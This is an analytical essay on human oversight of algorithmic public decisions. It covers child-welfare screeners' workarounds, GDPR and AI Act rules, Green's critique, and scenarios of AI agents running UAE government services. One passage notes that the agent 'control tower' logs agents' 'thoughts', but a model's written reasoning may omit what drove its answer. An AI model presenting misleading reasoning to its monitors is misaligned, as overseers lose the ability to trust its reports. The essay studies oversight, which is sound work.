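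Even a failure rate of 22 percent need not cancel out the time saved. If every summary saves 23 minutes, the failures cancel the saving only if each one costs the caseworker, on average, more than:

23 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 105 minutes

That is longer than it takes to read the whole transcript without the tool. But the caseworker loses time to an error only if she notices it. If she doesn't, the applicant bears the consequences, and he can do little to help catch the error because the department does not tell applicants that it uses the tool.

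The Home Office maintains that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). But a caseworker who saves 23 minutes by finishing a transcript in two-thirds of the usual time is presumably reading it faster or skipping parts of it. That is harmless when the summary is right, but the borders inspector found in 2025 that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied".

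It is also unclear whether the time saved will make the job easier. The Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when more than 80 percent of caseworkers already said they had too little time for a thorough interview. If it raises targets again because reading takes less time, staff will decide more cases in the same working day and be no less tired.

### Workarounds at a child-abuse hotline

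Researchers have studied workarounds more closely than burnout, because they can watch people use software. Much of the best fieldwork comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners caught many of the scores that a software fault had distorted. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the county's hotline in July 2021, observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022).

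The screeners knew little about the tool, even though the county had used it for five years. The county had published documentation online but deliberately told its staff little about the model so that they could not manipulate it. Screeners experimented instead, and some bet on what score a family would get. Others ran the calculation with and without a relative to see how much that person changed the score.

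**Changing what is entered.** An experiment of this kind becomes a workaround if the worker keeps the version with the score she prefers. The researchers do not report that anyone did so, and they note that staff could not change much without spoiling the case record. But screeners had some freedom in how they categorised the allegation, for example as neglect or as conflict between parent and child. One participant avoided going "super crazy on allegations" if that might raise the score unfairly. Such a workaround is almost impossible to detect, because the same choice can be an honest judgement about an ambiguous call.

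A supervisor who wants to close a case with a mandatory label has to seek a manager's exception through an override procedure and explain why. Supervisors often used this official route. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, calculated that supervisors closed 21 percent of such cases. The faulty-score study found about a third, but it used the scores staff actually saw and counted cases differently. Before cases reached this stage, colleagues also unofficially discussed puzzling scores across the room, although the protocol assigned each case to one screener and one supervisor.

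Staff sometimes store or exchange information outside the official system because the system has no place for what they need. Huynh cites research on Norway's welfare service in which social workers used other channels to obtain background the system did not provide. Huynh also cites a second study in which caseworkers contacted clients through social media. These channels may improve a decision, but if the client appeals, the official file may not contain the information the decision was based on.

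In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score contradicted their view, they explained it away by saying that the algorithm put too much weight on old records or lacked information about the family's circumstances, and they rarely changed their decision. The researchers found no evidence of principled resistance.

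Some staff disregard a tool because they have no time to use it properly. In the 2021 child-welfare study, 16 of the 20 participants said that high caseloads and other constraints kept them from using algorithms as intended. Caseworkers had to repeat one assessment of each child every six months, which in practice left time to interview only the foster parents. The completed forms therefore overstated what the agency knew about the children.

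In Allegheny County, an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory labels. Nobody knew what rate was acceptable, but several people felt they had exceeded it in some months. One participant described cases with a high score but a minor allegation and no present danger to the child. Staff sometimes sent such cases for investigation anyway, because they didn't want to be "accused of not using the tool".

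The families in these cases faced an investigation that the official handling the report thought unnecessary. Yet Allegheny County DHS (2024), the department that runs the hotline, lists reducing the number of intrusive investigations of low-risk families among the tool's main aims, and says that screeners always keep their discretion. The cases also burdened investigators, who complained to a supervisor that they were pointless. She could not easily explain herself because investigators do not see the score. In another case, she closed a report that scored 13, partly to spare investigators the work.

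The supervisors' fear may have been exaggerated, because the county never named a limit. An agency is right to look into a high override rate, but if managers discuss only overrides and never questionable agreements, staff will conclude that it is safer to agree with the score. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) criticises most research on people and AI for relying on isolated experiments. A laboratory study of trust would not have found people who distrusted a score and followed it anyway.

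### Have aged-care assessors altered their entries?

Australian aged-care assessors have a motive to change their scored answers, which are the only way they can influence the funding level. For example, if an assessor left out the help a woman gets from her daughter, the tool might rate the woman's needs as less well met and give her more money.

But no investigation appears to have shown that assessors do this. The allegation rests mainly on an anonymous Facebook group post quoted in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026). The writer, who claimed to approve assessments as a delegate, said that some assessors were not "clinically accurate" and that this affected the outcome. HelloCare presents the post as describing people gaming the system to help their clients, but in the quoted passage the writer does not say that the inaccuracies were deliberate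 or that they raised anyone's funding. Hurried or poorly trained assessors would also make inaccurate entries.

The department could check for this by having a second assessor visit a random sample of people and comparing the answers. If the first assessors' answers were consistently more severe, someone would still have to find out why, since a generous clinician and a dishonest one can fill in the form the same way. Publishing the formula would make manipulation easier, because assessors would know which answers matter most, but it would also let them report a faulty weighting. That is a good reason to publish it anyway and check a sample of entries.

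### Repairing errors and admitting prejudice

Allegheny's staff often had good reasons to distrust the tool's scores. Parents in custody disputes repeatedly reported each other, and each report could raise the score even when the child was in no danger. In one case the tool had counted the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with his child. The tool predicts what will happen over the next two years, while screeners mainly want to know whether a child is safe now. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary from a university research group, quotes a worker who saw no connection between a ten-year-old prison term and a family's present situation.

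Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with what the tool would have done on its own, assuming it had sent every case with a score of 15 or more for investigation. The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published corrected results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*:

| Share of children sent for investigation | Black children | White children | Gap |
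|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Staff kept the racial gap far smaller than the tool alone would have made it. However, the gap was about the same as before the tool arrived, so staff may have gone on deciding much as they always had. A smaller gap is also not necessarily better, because more children in one group may really be at risk.

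The comparison of accuracy is inconclusive. The tool alone was right 4.5 percentage points more often than the staff in the original data, but 2 points less often in the corrected data. The researchers counted an investigation as correct if the authorities later removed the child or someone soon reported the family again, and both outcomes depend partly on what the staff decided. The figures also cover all the decisions staff made with the tool, most of which involved no workaround.

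Elsewhere, staff discretion has widened racial gaps. Bail judges, for example, overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, access to a risk score reduced the unwarranted racial gap in investigations among low-risk children. A worker who ignored a Black child's low score could have undone that benefit. The Boston housing officials Lipsky described used workarounds to keep public housing projects segregated.

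Even well-meaning staff can work around a fault that doesn't exist. Allegheny's screeners believed that reports with more people in them got higher scores. Additional parents or alleged perpetrators did raise the score, but additional children lowered it. One supervisor thought that receiving welfare counted against a family, although the county had removed those records from the model in 2018. A screener who adjusted an entry to compensate for either supposed bias would have introduced an error. When an agency keeps staff ignorant of the model to prevent manipulation, those who still manipulate it therefore do so less accurately.

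### What the agency does not find out

An agency that relies on its log of overrides will miss most workarounds:

| What staff do | What the log records |
|---|---|
| Change an entry to get a different result | Agreement |
| Get a manager's exception | An override, with a reason |
| Keep information in another channel | A decision with part of its basis missing |
| Ignore the tool | Agreement or disagreement, depending on the score |
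| Accept a result they think is wrong | Agreement |

Suppose a tool scores 100 of 1,000 cases too high. Staff override the score in 20 cases, change an entry to lower it in 50 and accept it in 30. The log records only the 20 overrides, so the agency might conclude that the tool is wrong in 2 percent of cases when the true figure is 10 percent. An independent review of the files could find the 30 cases that staff accepted. It would probably miss the 50 with changed entries unless the reviewers also listened to the original calls, because each of those files now matches its score.

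In the United States, immigration officers' open dissent led ICE to change its detention tool, though not necessarily for the better. Allegheny County also responded to staff at first, adding the allegation categories to its model in 2018 because staff wanted the allegation itself to count. Later, staff who questioned a score in the comment field received either no answer or an explanation of why the score was right. Several gave up, and believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before. The analytics team could have mistaken this for growing trust if it had looked only at the log.

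Altered entries can also distort the next version of a tool. If screeners describe serious allegations mildly to keep scores down, and some of those children later come to harm, a model trained on the records will associate mild descriptions with harm. It will then give higher scores to families facing allegations that really are mild, and staff will have a new reason to alter their entries.

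## What the law requires of human involvement, and what makes review real

Many laws on automated decisions apply only if no person took part, so an agency has a legal reason to keep an official in the process even when she adds nothing to it. Regulators and courts have responded by examining what the official does before she signs the decision.

Suppose a hypothetical benefits officer approves about 300 software recommendations a day to pay or refuse claims, and overturns two or three. Her 450-minute working day allows about 90 seconds per claim. Reading a full file takes her six minutes, while glancing at the software's summary and clicking "approve" takes half a minute. She can therefore read at most 54 files a day and still get through them all, which leaves about 246 claims with only a glance. She is trained and has the power to overturn any result. Whether the law treats her approvals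 as human decisions depends partly on where she works.

### Article 22 and the meaning of "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right applies only when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The leading case is *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled on scores from SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

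If all three conditions hold, Article 22 prohibits the decision whether or not the person complains. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that are based on the person's explicit consent, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public agencies mostly rely on the last exception. The safeguards must include at least the right to have a person intervene, to state one's own view and to contest the decision. A government can therefore automate benefit decisions, but it needs a law that authorises it to do so.

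European data-protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidance rejects a literal reading of "solely", which would let an agency avoid the article by having an official click once. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green's survey of such rules, quotes the guidance.

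The benefits officer has the authority in all 300 cases but considers all the data in only 54. Article 22 protects the person whom a decision concerns, so the office presumably cannot use the 54 careful approvals to defend the 246 hurried ones. A claimant would struggle to prove which group he was in, because the officer's name is on every decision letter. The office could check this in a log of the documents she opened, if it kept one.

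### When the score is already the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after the agency gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and erase what was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

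That argument would have left her with nobody to ask, because SCHUFA, which had the information, had supposedly made no decision, and the lender that made the decision generally lacked the information. The Court avoided this by treating the score itself as the decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. German judges had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. As Verfassungsblog points out, the Court relied on that finding, so later cases will depend on what national judges find about how people use a particular score.

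The reasoning fits government closely when one body produces a risk score and another acts on it. How far it applies when a single agency does both is less clear, because people can ask that agency for the information it holds. In the Austrian jobseeker case, where one agency did both, the court relied in 2025 on advisers' authority to depart from the score.

The relevant figure for the benefits officer is how often she follows recommendations that hurt someone, not her overall approval rate of about 99 percent. If 40 of the day's recommendations are refusals and she overturns two, she follows 95 percent of them, which a court could well describe as "almost all". A careful officer with accurate software might produce the same 95 percent, but this matters less than it seems, because the person refused needs an explanation and a way to object either way.

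### What an explanation has to contain

People subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Case C-203/22, summarised in the CJEU press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), concerns what this means in practice. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor.

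The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an ordinary person cannot use it. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes a passage saying that the explanation has to be concise and easily accessible. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

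Such an explanation could help the shopkeeper whose housing allowance depends on the wrong year's income. She would see the mistake at once if she read, "The software used an income of €30,000, and below €22,000 it would have recommended payment." The regression equations behind Australia's aged-care funding would not help an applicant in the same way.

This right under the GDPR applies only if the decision is automated. If a court found that the benefits officer's review was meaningful, the claimant could lose his right to learn how the software had influenced her. French law avoids this problem by requiring agencies to tell people how an algorithm contributed, including the data and parameters it used, even if an official made the decision (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025, *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*).

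### The AI Act in welfare, education and migration

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates a list of "high-risk" uses, whether the decision is "solely" automated or the software only advises a person. The list includes systems that assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits, decide on school admissions, mark students' work, or help officials examine asylum and visa applications.

This list has gaps. The Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so Robodebt's averaging and the Home Office's IPIC tool would probably fall outside the Act. Kastanas and Pavlidis also point out that a listed system can escape the high-risk duties if its actual use poses little danger, but an unlisted system does not acquire them when an agency uses it in a way that seriously affects people.

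Three articles matter most to officials and claimants:

- Article 14 concerns design. The developer has to build the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it.
- Article 26 concerns the agency. It has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Article 86 concerns the person affected. Someone whom a decision significantly harms can ask the agency to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

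Article 86 applies even if an official made the final decision, so it helps claimants whom the GDPR might leave without an explanation. Articles 14 and 26 offer the officer limited help. She has a button for rejecting recommendations, the authority to use it, and training, but she lacks time, which Article 26 does not mention. A regulator could interpret "support" to include a manageable caseload. Without that interpretation, an office could formally comply even if she approves 246 claims after only glancing at each one.

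Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment must describe the arrangements for human oversight, but the agency does not have to show that they work. The July 2026 amendments, as published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), let agencies reuse parts of their data-protection assessments for this purpose and leave Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. They also rewrite the duty to train staff in AI, so that organisations must take measures to support staff's knowledge but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

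### The two-person check and its border exception

The European Commission's *Article 14* has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. One of them may be the person operating the system, according to a recital on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

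According to the wording reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A border agency therefore cannot decide on its own to skip the second person. But the exception covers many of the places where a false match does the most damage. The rule does not cover airport gates that compare a traveller with her passport, because confirming that someone is who she claims to be does not count as this kind of identification.

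It is uncertain how much protection a second person adds. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews in a simulated flight task made about as many automation-bias errors as people working alone. Separate checks, which the Act requires, may work better than checking together, but two officials who both trust the software can still make the same mistake.

### The dates as they now stand

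Most of these duties do not apply yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed the start for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in education and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The delay was meant to ensure that technical standards and support were ready first, according to the summary of the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

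Older systems get longer to comply. While the amendments were still a proposal, the law firm Kennedys expected in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that high-risk systems used by public authorities would have until 2 August 2030. The original *Article 111* of the Act gave certain large EU databases until 31 December 2030 if they were in service before 2 August 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex X* lists these databases, including the Entry/Exit System, ETIAS and the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on wanted and missing people. If ETIAS launches before August 2027, any AI in it would fall under the December 2030 deadline.

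### Britain, Canada and Australia

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Under the new rules, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a government could in principle decide that a glance from a benefits officer is enough.

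The new definition is clearer than the old one, but less depends on it because agencies may now automate most significant decisions as long as they inform people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, as many disability and care claims do. The regulator's draft guidance considers whether a reviewer has the power to change the result and the information to judge it. The officer can open that information with one click in every case, so she passes if the regulator asks only whether she has access to it, but she fails in 246 cases a day if it asks whether she could have used it.

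Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, including the immigration department, but not the provinces that run most social assistance. Departments first complete an impact assessment that assigns each system one of four levels. At the two lower levels, software may decide alone. At the two higher levels, the 2021 text that Green quotes requires "specific human intervention points" during the process and a final decision by a human. The officer's click would satisfy that wording. The directive's other duties, such as testing for bias, explaining decisions and publishing the impact assessment, protect claimants more because they apply even when an official signs.

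Australia has no general equivalent of Article 22, but in 2018 its Federal Court considered whether a computer-generated letter reflected a decision, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*. The tax office had sent a man a letter that appeared to cancel the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the office then said it had never decided to cancel the interest. Most of the judges agreed, because a decision requires a mental process and no official had gone through one. By the same reasoning, some of the benefits officer's approvals might not be decisions. The reasoning protected the government in that case, but a claimant might use it to challenge a refusal that nobody had considered.

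From 10 December 2026, Australian agencies' privacy policies must also disclose the use of software in decisions that could significantly affect people, including software that contributes substantially to a person's decision. In July 2026 the federal government announced a framework for automated decisions, three years after the Robodebt commission had called for legal reform. How much the framework helps someone in the officer's queue will depend on whether it covers software that only recommends, because a rule limited to fully automated decisions would have covered Robodebt but not the officer's 300 approvals.

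### Green's case against relying on human oversight

All these rules assume that a person with the right powers will catch the software's mistakes. Green examined 41 documents that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and manuals, and found that they seldom offer evidence for this assumption. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and ten of those concern American risk-assessment tools. Seven require "meaningful" involvement, but none defines it precisely.

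Green first argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. They tend to override good advice from algorithms and accept bad advice. Explanations do not generally help them tell the difference and can make them trust wrong results more. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. London police testing live facial recognition thought about three times as many of its matches were correct as actually were. Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

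He also argues that oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk of reoffending, because they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that is not allowed to change any.

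Oversight also shifts blame from leaders to the staff below them. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. Leaders, not those investigators, had decided to use such software.

Green does not want to remove officials and let software run alone. He proposes that an agency justify a high-stakes tool in writing before adopting it. It would first have to show that the use is not one that should be banned outright. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

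| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them | Only people |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and software to work together would also have to produce evidence that the combination works. He suggests experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's permission for surveillance technology since 2018.

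Under this scheme, the benefits office would have to show in advance that an officer with 90 seconds per claim improves on the software. It probably could not, so it would have to give her more time, send her fewer cases, or defend full automation openly.

### How far the critique holds

Green's first claim is too general. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, and reviewers have done better when they had information the software lacked. Examples include Europe's passenger-data officials and Allegheny County's call screeners, whose success Green acknowledges. A safer conclusion is that people seldom improve on software when they see only what it shows them.

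Review has purposes besides accuracy. A claimant may want to explain why last year's income is misleading and have someone respond, and a system that is accurate on average can still deny him that. This is a good argument for a conversation or a hearing, but it hardly supports having an official click through summaries, since nobody hears the claimant then either.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) defend human oversight in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on American public benefits, but accept part of the critique. They agree that agencies should first ask whether an algorithm is suitable at all. If it is, they want people involved in individual decisions and benefit recipients involved in the system's design and use. They concede a "dearth of research" on what oversight should look like in practice. Yet they also state that oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, and cite Green's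 article, which argues nearly the opposite.

Green's remedy has had little testing either. England's exams regulator consulted the public on its grading plans in April 2020 and received more than 12,000 responses, but this did not prevent the disaster in August. The regulator consulted on the principles of the method and published its accuracy tests only on the day students got their A-level results. That failure supports Green's demand for evidence beforehand, but it also suggests that public approval is a weak safeguard without such evidence. Elected leaders may also approve a harmful tool because they want what it does. ICE's removal of the release option was a policy choice, and politicians who favoured more detention would probably have approved it if they had reviewed it.

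His proposal about the burden of proof still holds despite these objections. An agency that relies on a reviewer to make a tool safe ought to know whether the reviewer actually does so. Article 27 of the AI Act already requires a description of the human oversight, so requiring test results as well would be a fairly small change.

### Measures that might improve review

Agencies have several ways to help a reviewer disagree when she should. The evidence for them is uneven:

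| Measure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the score | Tested on laypeople, with some success |
| Ask for reasons for accepting as well as rejecting | Only proposed |
| Protect time for reading files | Only proposed as a remedy for officials |
| Plant known errors | In use with airport security staff, whose task is different |
| Audit decisions that agree with the software | Benefits agencies audit samples of all decisions, but the effect on reviewers is unknown |
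| Independent appeal | Long in use, and corrects some individual errors |

If an officer records her own view before the software shows its recommendation, she cannot simply adopt it. Green considers this promising. In a 2021 online experiment by the computer scientist Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people advised on cutting carbohydrates from meals. Participants who were made to think before or while using the program's advice followed wrong suggestions less often than those who only received explanations, but they liked these designs less. There seems to be no comparable trial with officials deciding real claims, who have more expertise and more cases, and answer to a manager.

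Judging first takes time because she has to read the file. Doing this for all 300 claims would take 30 hours. But she could do it for the 40 recommended refusals, which would take four hours, and spend half a minute on each of the other 260, which would take a little over two hours. That would leave 80 minutes, enough to read 14 of the recommended payments in full as a random check. Everyone facing a refusal would get a proper review without any new staff. People the software underpaid would still depend on the random check or an appeal.

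**Giving reasons.** Requiring officials to give reasons for accepting a recommendation, as well as for rejecting one, would remove the imbalance in tools like IPIC. But officials may answer with empty phrases, as the poorly justified ICE releases suggest. Giving reasons for 300 approvals would also take the officer 100 minutes, at 20 seconds each. Asking her about a random tenth of them would take ten minutes. The question should be specific, such as which document confirmed the claimant's income.

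Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that agencies give reviewers dedicated roles, with time and support to analyse and overturn results. Giving officers more time is the most obvious remedy and among the least studied. A simple trial would randomly assign claims to officers with either 90 seconds or six minutes per case, then have independent reviewers check both groups' decisions. Extra time reduces the savings that justified the software, which may be why agencies rarely offer it.

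**Planted errors.** Airport X-ray machines in many countries insert fake weapons into images of real luggage, and screeners learn afterwards whether they caught them. One reason is that people overlook things they rarely encounter. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2013 that newly trained American airport screeners missed more weapons when weapons were rare. A benefits officer whose software is nearly always right faces a similar problem, although she is reviewing a recommendation rather than searching an image.

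If her office plants five wrong recommendations a day for 20 days and she catches 30 of the 100, her true detection rate is probably between about 21 and 39 percent. The office needs this figure, among others, to calculate whether her review reduces errors. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are crude, such as a claimant aged 200, she will catch them easily and her score won't show how well she catches real errors.

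**Audits of accepted recommendations.** An office could check a random sample of the automated recommendations its officers accepted. American states have long done this with food-stamp cases, whether or not anyone disputed them, and federal reviewers recheck some of the sampled cases. In fiscal year 2024 the national payment error rate was 10.93 percent, counting both overpayments and underpayments. The food-stamp audits show why auditors need independence. States can face penalties for high error rates, and the federal government published no national rate for 2015 or 2016 because it found the data from most states unreliable. Several states later paid settlements over allegations that they had manipulated their reviews.

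**Independent appeal.** An appeal to someone outside the agency gives a claimant a reviewer with no targets to meet and no colleague to contradict. Green objects that it puts the burden on people after a decision has harmed them, and that many lack the knowledge or means to use it. The officer's caseload supports his objection. If the officer refuses 38 claims a day over 220 working days, that is 8,360 refusals a year. If claimants appealed one refusal in a hundred, a tribunal would see about 84.

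An office could increase that number by sending every refused claimant an explanation that meets the standard in C-203/22 and states the income or other fact that would have changed the result. A claimant who can see that the software used the wrong year's accounts knows what to appeal. The tribunal also needs the power to substitute its own decision, because if it could only check whether the officer followed the procedure, it would uphold most of the 246 decisions she only glanced at.

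## Scenarios of government run largely by AI agents

Longer reading times, planted errors and audits improve review only while officials still look at individual cases, and AI agents could take over much of that work too. No state has gone that far, so the evidence consists of announcements, early deployments and scenarios. A scenario describes a possible course of events and the conditions it would require. It is not a forecast and gives no probability, but it can help a government identify in advance when a change would become hard to undo.

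### The Emirates' plan for half of government

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious declared plan. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the government would move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, quotes him as saying the move was for "autonomous execution and decision-making". He added that the government would assess ministers partly on how fast they made the change.

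In May the cabinet told each minister to lead a team for the project, according to Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations*. It also approved training for 80,000 federal employees. Mohammad Al Gergawi, who chairs the project's executive committee, wants these employees to be able to do the work of 800,000. WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026) reports that he also said training would count towards promotions and appraisals.

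On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries will build and run their agents. The targets in WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) include cutting operation times by at least half and improving the "quality and accuracy" of government output by 90 percent. If more than 53 percent of decisions are already correct, that share cannot rise by 90 percent, so the target presumably means 90 percent fewer errors. No starting error rate seems to be public. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the government named its first 17 technology partners on 27 November.

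It is unclear what counts towards the UAE's 50 percent target. The strategy's wording in November, "models supported by Agentic AI", could include a service where an agent prepares a decision and an employee makes it. Mohamed Roushdy, a finance-company IT chief quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, thinks the target is achievable on that looser definition but considers fully autonomous decisions in complex areas much harder.

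Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, has explained that the figure came from a mapping of all government services, which found that about 70 percent could tolerate some use of AI. In the other 30 percent the risk of a mistake was too high, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. To reach half of all services, the government would have to convert about five in every seven that it considers suitable, which leaves little room to abandon those that go badly.

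People keep several roles under the plan. Under a design guide from August, agents should get the customer's approval before acting, pass unusual cases to an employee and let the customer object, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026). Every agent must also connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and "thoughts". People and other agents audit its work, according to WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026). A log of actions would be valuable evidence, but the "thoughts" are less dependable because the reasoning a language model writes out can omit what determined its answer, as Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023.

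The most important limit is that no agent may make a decision that could affect a person's livelihood. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports that Al Olama called this a red line in October and gave passport renewal as an example of low-risk work. But The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reports that Mira, a government assistant due in March 2027, will start with work permits as well as passports, health care and education. Few decisions affect a foreign worker's livelihood more than whether he gets a work permit. Mira would comply with the rule if it only gathered the documents and an official decided, or if agents could grant permits but not refuse them. The government does not seem to have said which it intends.

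So far the agents have mostly done simple work. The first four federal ones, launched in May, handle procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes them largely as aids to staff. Individual emirates have gone further. Abu Dhabi's system renews some licences and medical appointments before anyone asks, Ajman used an agent to renew a trade licence in July, and Dubai's utility says it made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in under 90 days. None of these examples involves judging whether someone deserves help. They come from WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), which relies on the agencies' own accounts.

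Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, in *Beware of Government by AI*, call the plan reckless. They imagine a single mother whose childcare benefit stops after an agent flags her bank account, and who then appeals one automated system's decision to another. They wrote before Al Olama announced the red line, which appears to rule out such a case. The past cases they cite are better evidence of what can happen without a red line. In Arkansas and Idaho, where algorithms replaced nurses in assessing home care, some severely disabled people lost 20 to 50 percent of their care before courts intervened.

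### A border post and a benefits office

Two constructed scenarios follow a border post and a benefits office as each hands more work to agents:

| Step | Border post | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | An officer questions each traveller and sees a suggestion to admit or to look further | A caseworker reads each claim and sees a suggested payment |
| AI drafts and a human approves | An agent questions travellers at a kiosk and writes the decision, which an officer signs | An agent collects the records and writes the decision, which a caseworker approves |
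| A human sees only exceptions | Gates admit most travellers, and officers meet those the agent doubts | The agent pays or refuses ordinary claims, and caseworkers receive the unclear ones |
| No human sees individual cases | The agent admits and refuses, and officials set limits and read totals | The agent decides claims and objections, and officials set rules and read totals |

While AI only advises, officials can still meet all four conditions of meaningful involvement (power, information, time and freedom to disagree without penalty). The border officer hears the traveller's answers, and the caseworker has the file. If the software works badly, the office can switch it off and continue working the same day.

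Once an agent drafts the decisions, officials lose information. The border officer reads a summary of an interview she did not hear, so she cannot tell whether the traveller misunderstood a question. The caseworker sees the shopkeeper's income from last year, but learns that the shop has been closed all winter only if the agent asked. Officials usually have less time for each case too, because managers adopt drafting to process more cases. Both officials can still reject a draft, but they have less freedom to do so if their minister has to meet an adoption target. This step resembles the screen-level bureaucracy described by Bovens and Zouridis. An office could probably reverse it within months, while it still employs people who used to do the interviews.

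When officials see only exceptional cases, they have no power, information or time in the others, and their freedom to disagree has no effect there. In the exceptional cases, they may have more of all four than before, because an officer who sees 20 travellers a day can question each of them properly.

Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on what happens to everyone else. The border agent admits ordinary travellers and refers doubtful cases to an officer. The shopkeeper's benefits claim is complete but her income last year was too high, so the benefits agent refuses it without telling a caseworker. The office could avoid much of this harm by letting the agent approve claims but sending every proposed refusal to a person. Returning ordinary cases to staff takes longer, perhaps a year or two, because the office has to hire and train people for them again.

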